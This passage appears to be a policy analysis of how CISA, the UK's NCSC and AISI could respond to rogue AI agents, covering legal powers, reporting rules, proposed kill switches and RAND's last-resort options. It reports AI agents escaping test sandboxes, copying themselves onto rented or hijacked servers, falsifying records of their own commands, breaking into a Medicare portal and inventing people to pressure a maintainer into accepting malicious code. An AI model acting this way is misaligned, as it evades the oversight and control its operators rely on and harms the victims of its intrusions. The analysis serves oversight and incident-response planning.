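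In the model, cutting the network connections that an agent's copies use to spread reduces r to nearly zero, but it doesn't remove the surviving copies, which can start again once the connections return. Gruetzemacher therefore insists on removing the threat before relaxing the emergency measures, and warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies behind to restart when the measures are relaxed. Automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges may be enough for accidents with no opponent, such as several automated systems driving one another into a spiral, because the trouble ends when the connection breaks. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures against an agent that adapts.

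### An intruder rather than a worm?

Cybersecurity agencies have long dealt with adaptable opponents. Human hackers change tools when blocked, delete logs, trick employees and bribe insiders. Perhaps a rogue agent is better compared to a human intruder than to malware.

Some human intruders now leave most of the work to AI agents. Just Security lists a China-linked group that used Claude for espionage with very little human input, a month-long operation against several Mexican government agencies, and a 2026 attack on Taiwan that officials suspected came from China-linked hackers. A victim might therefore see much the same activity whether a foreign intelligence service had sent the agent or it was acting on its own.

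Much of the comparison still holds if the agent is treated as an intruder. Teams that respond to skilled hackers look for odd behaviour, such as an account suddenly reading files it has never needed before, rather than relying on signatures. They assume that the intruder may be reading their emails, and they try to find every way in before closing any of them, since a half-finished eviction would warn the intruder. These methods should also work on an agent, as should the habit of doubting a stranger who is in a hurry for approval.

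The most obvious difference is that a hacking group has to recruit and train its members, while an agent with its weights and machines to run them on can double its number of copies in about an hour, as in the Palisade experiments. An agent's motive can also be harder to predict. Criminals want money and spies want secrets, so defenders can guess what to guard, but Hugging Face could hardly have guessed that its intruders wanted the answers to a test. Diplomacy, sanctions and arrests work on people and governments, so they would have no effect on an agent with no operator.

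The comparison with human intruders tends to obscure a difference that favours the defender. Hackers evicted from a network can try again, but an agent that runs only on hijacked machines is gone once its last copy is deleted, at least until somebody launches another. Copies of one model probably also share weaknesses, so a trap that catches one has a fair chance of catching the rest.

An agency would therefore do well to hunt a rogue agent as it would an intruder and count the remaining copies as it would a worm's. Experience with intruders or worms doesn't help it repair the model. Only the developer or someone else with the weights can attempt that.

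### Options of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what could be done if the hunt failed and the copies were everywhere. He assumed an AI that had spread across the world's computers, or soon would, and that posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to this. He looked only at measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and found three.

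The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the effect is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people would need as much as the AI did. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for a first strike.

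No single switch can shut down the internet, though doing so sounds milder. Disrupting the system that tells networks where to send traffic would require simultaneous control of nearly all the large backbone companies, many of them outside the United States. Another approach is to attack the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once other servers' saved copies had expired, but a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and a great many private links.

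Vermeer judges that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would remain, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

His third option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could, which might give the hunter a decisive advantage. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter capable enough to win might also be too independent to control.

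He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He concludes that governments cannot rely on any of them, so they should plan together beforehand and put great effort into prevention. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or dividing up a network, because they would not reach the whole world. Where authorities can identify specific targets, he expects such measures to work better and do less damage. They require someone with the legal power to order them, or a company willing to carry them out.

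## What could CISA do today about a rogue agent?

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to act against a rogue agent, but it can only ask everyone else. A company can refuse, whether it trained the model, rents out the server or owns the machine the agent broke into. Most would probably help, since few businesses want a rogue agent on their systems or the bad publicity. Problems are more likely when nobody has a reason to call CISA.

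### Orders for federal agencies, requests for everyone else

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the Department of Homeland Security can, through CISA, issue binding directives that tell civilian agencies how to deal with known security risks. In an emergency, it can require an agency to take any lawful step with that agency's own computers. These powers do not cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

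In December 2020, after Russian hackers put malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately. In 2017, the year before CISA became an agency, the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove all products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. An order like the one on SolarWinds could take federal servers offline if a rogue agent were spreading among them. An order like the one on Kaspersky could end the government's use of a developer's models, which would give a reluctant developer a commercial reason to cooperate.

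CISA has no such authority over private companies. It can offer the haulage firm in Ohio advice, tools and a team to help with the clean-up, but the firm can refuse. CISA cannot search the firm's server, make a cloud provider close an account or make a developer shut down a model.

CISA has only one power to compel private companies to hand over information, and it is narrow. CISA's staff scan the internet for machines with known weaknesses and often cannot tell who owns one. When that happens and the machine appears to be part of critical infrastructure, CISA has been able since 2021 to subpoena the internet provider for the customer's name and contact details so that it can warn the customer. CISA cannot use the subpoena to see what is on the machine, and home computers are exempt.

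CISA's subpoena power could help against an agent on hijacked machines, since the weakness that let the agent in is often still there for CISA to find. It is almost useless against an agent on a rented server. CISA must find a specific weakness before it can ask who is using a machine, and an agent that promptly installed security updates might never give it one. CISA also cannot use the subpoena to get a developer's logs.

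When somebody refuses to help, CISA therefore depends on the FBI. CISA helps victims and the FBI pursues the culprits, a division of work that goes back to a presidential directive of July 2016. The FBI can ask a court for a warrant, and federal prosecutors can demand records through a grand jury. The FBI also wants to hear about intrusions early. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted Countershift, a six-step programme partly intended to streamline reporting. A company that finds a rogue agent on its network might reasonably be unsure whether to call CISA or the FBI first.

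### Would it count as an incident?

Much of CISA's work starts with an "incident", so the legal definition of that word matters. The part of the US Code that governs CISA defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers a computer system or the information on it. The danger to information may be to its integrity (someone alters it), confidentiality (someone sees it who shouldn't) or availability (the people who need it cannot get it).

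The law on federal agencies' own security defines an incident more broadly. It covers any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of data or a computer system, and any event that "constitutes a violation or imminent threat of violation of law, security policies, security procedures" or rules on acceptable use.

Suppose a small business sets up an agent to sell translations online and gives it a wallet to pay its costs. Without being asked, the agent rents a second server from a cloud provider, installs an open-weight model, and starts a copy of itself there. The copy also sells translations, pays for its server on time, and doesn't break into any computers. A month later the business closes, and no one is left who knows the copy exists.

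This is hard to call an incident under CISA's own definition. The copy hasn't altered anyone's data, read anyone's secrets or kept anyone from using a machine. It even has a sort of lawful authority to be there, since the provider agreed to rent it the server. The wider definition would probably cover the copy if it had signed up under a false name, because that would break the provider's rules and possibly the law. But that definition is meant for agencies protecting federal systems, and the copy is not on one.

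The answer could depend on how the agent got its weights. If it had copied a private model from its developer's servers, the theft would be an incident at the developer, even if the copy did no harm afterwards. Breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw would also be an incident. So the gap covers only agents that run an open-weight model on a rented server and earn money legally. Few rogue agents could sustain themselves this way because profits would be thin, and the FBI could investigate any that turned to fraud. The gap still matters because it covers the period when the agent has one server and one hosting provider and is easiest to stop.

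The cloud provider's contract almost certainly lets it close an account that breaks its terms, so it doesn't need a new law to act. But it has little reason to look for such accounts, and CISA can only ask it to.

### Who has to tell CISA?

The known break-ins of 2026 would count as incidents under either definition, even though the agents at Hugging Face were only trying to get the answers to a test. But no one seems to have been legally required to tell CISA about any of these break-ins. Only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to it, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and no American agency is among the known victims. Other organisations may report voluntarily, and a federal programme can keep what they submit from public disclosure.

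More organisations will have to report incidents once CISA's final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, takes effect. Certain critical infrastructure companies will then have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. In July 2026 it expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), which attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

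The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Many commenters on the draft wanted it to cover less, require less work and match other federal reporting rules more closely. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

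The rule will fit rogue agents badly even when it is in force, because CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the victim. If it had applied in July and covered Hugging Face, the company would have had three days to tell CISA about the intrusion. OpenAI would have had no duty to report what its agents had done to another company. But it might have had to report as a victim of its own agents, since they had taken control of its package server and later of a cluster on its research network.

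A break-in that the victim doesn't notice would expose a worse problem. Suppose the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal had instead entered one run by the American Medicare agency. That agency already has to report incidents to CISA, but its staff can't report a break-in they haven't noticed. The developer would know about it, perhaps for weeks, but CIRCIA would not require the developer to tell anyone.

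On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that any organisation can use. Mascellino notes that the form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A rogue agent could fit several of these or none. The British agent that invented people to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code used social engineering. OpenAI's agents, loose on OpenAI's own network with passwords they should not have had, were closer to an insider threat. If victims file such cases under different headings, CISA may struggle to connect them.

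### Whose crime is it?

Criminal law is harder to apply to agents that do break in. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids unauthorised access to computers, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. They cannot put a model on trial, so they would have to prove that a person or company had that knowledge or intent.

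According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, how hard it is to prosecute hacking by an AI agent depends on what the operator asked for. Someone who tells an agent to hack a target is in much the same position as someone who uses any other hacking tool. If the operator gave only vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court would have to ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing. An operator who avoided finding out what the agent was doing might still be liable, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If neither the developer nor the operator could have expected the break-in, proving intent may be impossible. In June 2026 the White House directed the Justice Department to give priority to cases involving AI. When the advisory was published on 30 July, no court had ruled on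 anyone's criminal liability for hacking that an AI agent did by itself.

The firm added that ignoring warnings, disabling safety controls and failing to respond to repeated signs of trouble could all count against an operator. Four weeks later, OpenAI published its technical report, which describes disabled filters, an alarm that did not stop the test and a quick restart. A prosecutor could cite each of these against the company, but OpenAI's investigators did not understand what the agents were doing, and carelessness does not amount to intent. A conviction looks unlikely based on what OpenAI has published.

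Victims may do better by suing, which the same act allows. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, because its browser agent kept using Amazon customers' password-protected accounts, with the customers' permission, after Amazon had told it to stop. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is on hold while an appeals court considers the case. The law firm Alston & Bird finds it significant that the judge applied the ordinary rules on computer access to an autonomous agent and focused on Amazon's refusal of permission rather than on who had directed each visit. California has also passed a law that generally stops defendants from escaping civil liability just by arguing that the AI acted on its own. These developments help victims recover their costs, but a lawsuit is far too slow to stop an agent that is still running.

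Intent could also matter during an outbreak. Since 2016, a federal rule of criminal procedure has let one judge authorise the FBI to remotely access damaged computers across many districts when investigating certain hacking offences. All of those offences require somebody to have acted knowingly or intentionally. At the start, investigators would have good reason to suspect a human culprit, and a judge would probably sign the warrant. The legal basis would look weaker if they then established that there was no culprit, which is also when the agent would be hardest to stop by other means.

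### Advice for people who use agents

CISA's work on AI agents so far has mostly been publishing advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026, before any of the year's escapes was public. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published it with CISA, the NCSC, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) listed "emergent behaviors" and gaps in accountability among the risks that prompted the guidance.

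Beyond the general advice to limit what agents can reach, the law firm Reed Smith picked out some more specific recommendations. An organisation should decide in advance when a person must approve an action, and not leave that choice to the agent. It should stop agents from changing their own permissions, let them use only approved tools, and test them in a separate environment before giving them more freedom. For risky decisions, it can require several agents to agree and a person to check.

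This is sensible advice for an organisation that knows it has an agent. It would have helped the translation business, which could have barred its agent from renting servers, but not the cloud provider that unknowingly hosted the copy.

### Advice for people who test agents

In October CISA, the NSA and the AI centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for the companies that build and test the most capable agents.

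Two press articles and an NSA announcement describe the same document, although the press coverage can give the impression that there were two. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes its advice on securing the sandboxes in which companies test models, while *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes its advice on responding to incidents. The NSA issued its own announcement on 20 October, four days after Johnson's article.

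Its title uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of the usual "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human, but the American government now uses the term for AI in general, so a control failure in an ordinary customer-service agent could be an "SI" incident. The AI centres at NIST and the NSA both have "Super Intelligence" in their names. In October the State Department required the term in all its official communications, according to a headline from the federal technology news site Nextgov.

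The ten practices fall into five stages. Most of them address something that went wrong in 2026, as the last column of the table shows.

| Stage | Practices | A failure in 2026 that they address |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff and procedures ready. | OpenAI's sandbox could reach a package server that could reach the internet |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitors. | Agents falsified some records of their own commands |
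| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Contain and shut down unwanted activity. | OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an alarm |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting. | Agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI restarted its tests |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Tell the public. | OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had on record |

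Much of this is ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies tie many of the practices to NIST's existing framework. They attribute what is new mainly to the agents' ability to act on their own and their skill at hacking. They also note that agents do not behave the same way every time, so one clean test run is less reassuring.

Some of the detailed recommendations would be unusual in an older security manual. Companies should expect their own agents to find and exploit mistakes in the test environment frequently. They should limit communication between agents to intended channels, which would rule out a message board like the one on OpenAI's package server. They should tell agents plainly what is out of bounds, which AISI had not always done. They should also closely watch any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without supervision. This last recommendation,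 which is voluntary, is the closest official American advice comes to addressing self-copying.

Other recommendations depend on people. NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to practise their response, agree on a severity scale, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached them. Such a reporting channel would have been useful to Hugging Face in July. Johnson reports that the agencies also want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a test, and warn against relying only on AI systems to control other AI systems. Companies may find that warning hard to follow. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their tests because there is too much data for people to read.

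The agencies also named the kind of event that is hard to fit under CISA's law, an "SI control incident". It happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass the limits or oversight its operator imposed, even if no one outside the company is affected. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that in a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent that makes payments without permission may cause only a control incident.

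The copy that sells translations would qualify, provided that its operator had never allowed the original agent to rent servers or start copies. An agent hijacked by an attacker would not, since the agencies count the attacker's orders as instructions. In its announcement, NSA (2026) described control incidents as having real-world effects and gave only examples involving networks, data and break-ins, so a reader who saw only the announcement might not think of an agent that quietly pays for its own servers.

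The new category has no legal force. Practice 9 is to notify the government, but companies can legally ignore it, and CISA cannot demand a report. Johnson writes that many of the developers' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer, so a great deal may depend on companies' willingness to report them.

### Staff, money and leadership

CISA would have to handle any of these cases with far fewer people than it had two years ago. More than 1,000 people had left by November 2026, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). Since that was a third of the workforce, CISA probably had somewhat more than 3,000 employees at the start of 2025 and somewhat more than 2,000 after the cuts. In May 2026, Axios reported that the president's budget for the following year would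 cut up to $707 million and 766 more posts. CISA was also planning to hire at the time, so its eventual size is hard to predict.

Matishak and Smalley also wrote that CISA's budget had fallen by "billions". That is hard to believe because the agency's budget was about $3 billion a year, and the same news site wrote "millions" nine days later.

CISA is particularly weak in AI expertise. As of May, it had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source told Axios that CISA was "at the table, not in the game" when the government discussed how to respond to models such as Mythos. To respond to a rogue agent, CISA would need to understand the developer's logs and judge the developer's explanation of them, and it could not acquire those skills in the middle of an emergency.

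CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. Nick Andersen's legal time limit as acting director expired on 24 September, but he stayed on through a bureaucratic manoeuvre. On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. The nomination restarted Andersen's time limit. Andersen is well liked and widely considered effective, so the vacancy has probably done less damage than the staff cuts.

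At his confirmation hearing on 19 November, LoSapio called CISA "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He promised senators to analyze the gaps left by the cuts. He gave only general answers about how he would restore the agency, according to Geller (2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

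The comparison with 911 fairly describes CISA's legal position. The agency can take reports and send help, but it learns little about incidents that nobody reports.

LoSapio may not get the job soon. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to delay a vote on his nomination by placing holds on it after his remarks about the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). If the Senate doesn't vote before it adjourns in December, Trump will have to nominate him again in January, when Democrats take control of the chamber.

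### CISA and the five duties

The table scores CISA's current authority to carry out the five duties of a lead agency. A score of 0 means CISA has no real way to carry out the duty. A 1 means it can do so only for federal agencies, or only if others cooperate. A 2 would mean it could do so on its own authority, wherever the agent was.

| Duty | Developer-hosted | Rented | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
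| Detect the agent | 0: the evidence is in the developer's logs | 0: the account looks like any other | 1: CISA watches federal civilian networks but few others |
| Receive reports | 1: voluntary | 1: voluntary | 1: compulsory for federal civilian agencies, voluntary for others until the CIRCIA rule takes effect |
| Decide what to do | 0: the developer decides | 0: the cloud provider decides | 1: CISA decides for federal civilian agencies; other owners decide for themselves |
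| Stop the agent | 1: CISA can ask the developer | 1: CISA can ask the provider | 1: CISA can order federal agencies and ask other owners |
| Answer for the result | 0: no agency has this job | 0: no agency has this job | 1: CISA answers for helping victims, and the FBI for finding culprits |
| Total out of 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

These scores measure authority, which is a poor guide to results. A developer that learns its agent has escaped has strong reasons to shut it down, as OpenAI eventually did, so a request from CISA may be enough. The equally low score for rented servers is more worrying, because the provider may not know it is hosting a rogue agent and CISA may have no way of finding out.

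The score of 5 for hijacked machines is generous because it reflects what CISA can do on federal computers, and most machines an agent might hijack are not federal. If the agent avoided federal systems, CISA's scores for detecting it and deciding what to do would both fall to 0, and its total would drop to 3.

Even on federal systems, CISA's authority may be weaker in practice than its formal powers suggest. An inspector general's report in September 2026 found that the government's cyber directives "lack teeth", according to a Federal News Network headline. That weakness matters more for a rogue agent than for most problems the directives cover, because a delay in disconnecting an infected server gives the agent time to copy itself elsewhere, whereas a late software update usually puts only the agency itself at risk.

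## What could the UK's National Cyber Security Centre do?

The NCSC could give much the same help as CISA against a rogue agent, but it has even less power to compel anyone to act. CISA can order a federal agency to disconnect a server, while the NCSC can only recommend this to a British government department. Companies can also ignore the NCSC's advice. Other British bodies hold the powers to compel, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has been debating since January 2026, would give the most important new ones to ministers.

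### Who does what in Britain

Two of the NCSC's services would be useful against an agent running on hijacked or rented machines. Its Early Warning service alerts subscribed organisations when the NCSC learns of suspicious activity on their networks. Its takedown service asks hosting companies to remove malicious websites. Both services depend on the cooperation of these organisations and companies.

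The NCSC is not a regulator, which probably helps it, because victims can speak frankly to a body that cannot fine them. It has also agreed with the data protection regulator not to pass on what victims tell it in confidence without their consent. A developer whose agent had misbehaved might call the NCSC for the same reasons, though it could also decide not to.

The National Crime Agency (NCA) investigates serious cybercrime, much as the FBI does. In 2024 it led the international operation that seized the website of LockBit, a ransomware gang. But the NCA needs a suspected crime to investigate, and under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 a hacker must know that the access is unauthorised. Like the American law, the Act is hard to apply to an AI agent that nobody told to hack. In June 2026 the Liberal Democrats, who consider the Act outdated, proposed requiring ministers to review it, but MPs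 did not vote on the proposal.

Regulators for sectors such as energy, water, transport and health enforce the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. They can inspect companies, fine them and require them to report serious disruption. The regulations also cover cloud providers, but a provider would not have to report a rogue agent that rented a server and paid on time, because the agent would not disrupt its service.

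AISI, which tests the most capable models, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026). It depends on developers for access to models before release. Narayan told MPs in October that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with developers and the American government to keep that access.

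If a rogue agent turned up on the dental practice's server in Leeds, the NCSC could tell the practice how to remove it, the NCA could look for a culprit, and AISI could advise on how the agent's model tends to behave. The practice is too small to fall under the regulations, so a regulator probably wouldn't get involved, and the practice would be free to do nothing.

GCHQ, the NCSC's parent organisation, has stronger powers. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a Secretary of State (a senior minister) can give it a warrant to interfere with computers in the interests of national security. Such a warrant does not require a human culprit, so GCHQ could act where the FBI's legal basis might be weaker. However, a few infected servers would hardly threaten national security. The warrant would be more useful in a large outbreak, after advice and requests had failed.

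### What the NCSC has said about rogue agents

The NCSC's main public reaction to the summer's incidents came from its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. After the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, he called the events a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose", according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). He wanted strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. His advice also applied to AISI, which had not been watching its agent in real time either.

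On 20 August the NCSC warned organisations that use agents that these systems can do things nobody intended or approved, and that the risk grows with their autonomy. It urged organisations to limit what their agents can reach, monitor those agents and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). This advice was similar to the joint guidance of May, which Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises as a reminder that a human remains accountable for what an agent does.

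Like CISA's advice, all this is for people who have an agent and can still control it, not for a company that finds somebody else's agent on its network.

Much of what the NCSC has published since then is about people who use AI to attack. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Fixing those weaknesses would also keep out rogue agents, though the warning is about attacks by people.

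On 12 October, Narayan announced the first official plan to involve the NCSC in responding to rogue agents. He said the government was working with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and he promised a specialist capability for major incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) justifies the plan on the grounds that a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. It also names loss of control as a risk to essential services.

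Narayan did not say who would be in charge. His statement came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, and he described a separate AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister. If an agent had got loose the next day, the NCSC would have been one of several bodies expecting to be contacted.

### The expert that was also the operator

AISI knows more about these agents than any other part of the British government. It also ran the agent that tried to slip malicious code into a project on GitHub. AISI handled the discovery well. It says its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alarm, and it published its findings a week later, on 4 August. It told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. OpenAI took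 far longer to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

This experience arguably makes AISI better suited to respond to the next incident. Its staff have worked with models whose safety filters were switched off, and have traced an agent's deception through its records. No other British body has done both in a real incident. If AISI had never run risky tests, it would know less about what agents do when nobody stops them.

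But AISI also had to judge its own conduct. It decided what counted as an unauthorised action, how far the wording of its own tasks was to blame and how close the agent came to causing harm. Nothing suggests that it got these wrong, and its report was unflattering, but outsiders must rely on AISI's account for most of this. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is separate from both the airlines and their regulator, investigates plane crashes. No equivalent body investigates incidents involving rogue agents.

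AISI's influence makes this more awkward. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister on AI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If one person still held both roles during an AISI incident, the prime minister would be advised by someone who worked for the organisation under scrutiny.

The NCSC could supply a second opinion because it did not run the tests, but it would be in a weaker position to do so if the agent were its own. Government pilots have used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the code of 18 departments, and Narayan has ordered an urgent extension of the programme. According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, the work on using such models in the government's defences is led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with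 the science department. The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would consist of AI agents. An agent hunting for weaknesses in government systems has wide access and a task that resembles hacking, so the NCSC may one day have to explain how one of its own agents escaped. The government would do well to decide in advance who would investigate such a case.

### A switch for data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative backbencher, made the first attempt to give the state a power over runaway AI. He proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The bill updates the 2018 regulations and extends them to data centres above a certain size. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that it covers these data centres if they provide services in Britain, even if the company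 is established elsewhere.

Under his clause, whose wording is in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), regulations could give these powers to a Secretary of State. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system, meaning one that the bill is concerned with.
2. An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys has caused this or contributed to it.
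3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime. Companies could ask the High Court to cancel enforcement measures or order compensation.

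The exercises may be the most useful part. In a real emergency, data centre staff would have to confirm that the shutdown order was genuine, find the right machines and avoid taking a hospital's records offline. They are more likely to manage that if they have practised.

The clause doesn't mention the NCSC. A Secretary of State could designate it to enforce the rules, because the clause allows for a "person designated". But enforcement would mean closing premises and turning off equipment, which is very different from the NCSC's present work. A more natural role would be to advise the minister on whether the three conditions held, and the minister would need that advice.

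The clause would also fail to cover many rogue agents. It defines an AI system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, can use it. A literal reading excludes the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released it. The definition probably also excludes a copy that an agent has set up for itself on a rented server, since nobody else is using that copy. The requirement of catastrophic risk excludes every incident of 2026. A British minister's order would also have little effect on a data centre in Texas.

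That last weakness matters because the leading models come from abroad. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that Britain is not sovereign over AI unless it can shut AI down on its own soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. This is a fair argument for a switch in Britain, but such a switch wouldn't help with an agent whose model runs in another country.

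Eleven MPs from several parties supported the clause, but the government did not endorse it. The Commons debated it with many other proposals on 16 June but did not vote on it. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on only three amendments, which concerned reliance on foreign technology, a register of hostile states, and sharing information with foreign authorities. The government won all three votes, and the bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

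Another proposal in the same debate, amendment 6, would have given the NCSC a definite job (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The NCSC serves as the national computer security incident response team that the regulations call for. When notified of an incident that it thought materially involved AI, it would have had 72 hours to send the technical details to AISI. The idea was modest, but it addressed a real weakness, because the people who receive reports and the people who understand the models work in different organisations. MPs did not vote on that amendment either.

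The bill already contains a power that might do some of what Sobel wanted. Part 4 lets a Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies in the interests of national security. A minister could perhaps use it to make a British data centre isolate a dangerous agent. This power would also belong to the minister, who would probably rely on the NCSC and the rest of GCHQ for information about the threat. Sobel's clause would mostly add preparation, since a general power to give directions doesn't ensure that anyone has the equipment or training to carry them out.

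### The government's own clause

Members of the House of Lords took up the idea after the summer's incidents. In early September they called for emergency powers that included an AI kill switch, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The other half of the problem, as the headline suggests, was British firms' reliance on foreign technology. In his statement five weeks later, Narayan wanted to consider how companies could report near misses, how to reduce AI risks that spread across organisations, and how to learn from AI incidents. He did not propose a kill switch.

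The NCSC could sensibly start by collecting reports of near misses. Under the existing regulations, companies report incidents that have seriously disrupted a service, but few of the known escapes disrupted anything. The British agent's failed attempt on GitHub and the Medicare breach were both important warnings, though neither disrupted services much.

On 19 October the government tabled its own clause. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

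Critics read it as much broader. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre depended on its model, even if the model was open-weight and the developer no longer controlled it.

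Both descriptions may be accurate, because a clause that leaves the details to later regulations can have a narrow purpose and still permit a great deal. The government also introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, when peers had little time to examine it, so Smith's complaint about scrutiny has some force.

She also worries that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose quick access to them. She cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures suggest that regulation delays or prevents some releases, but they don't measure how much effect this clause would have. A developer that kept a model out of Britain might also be less willing to let AISI test it.

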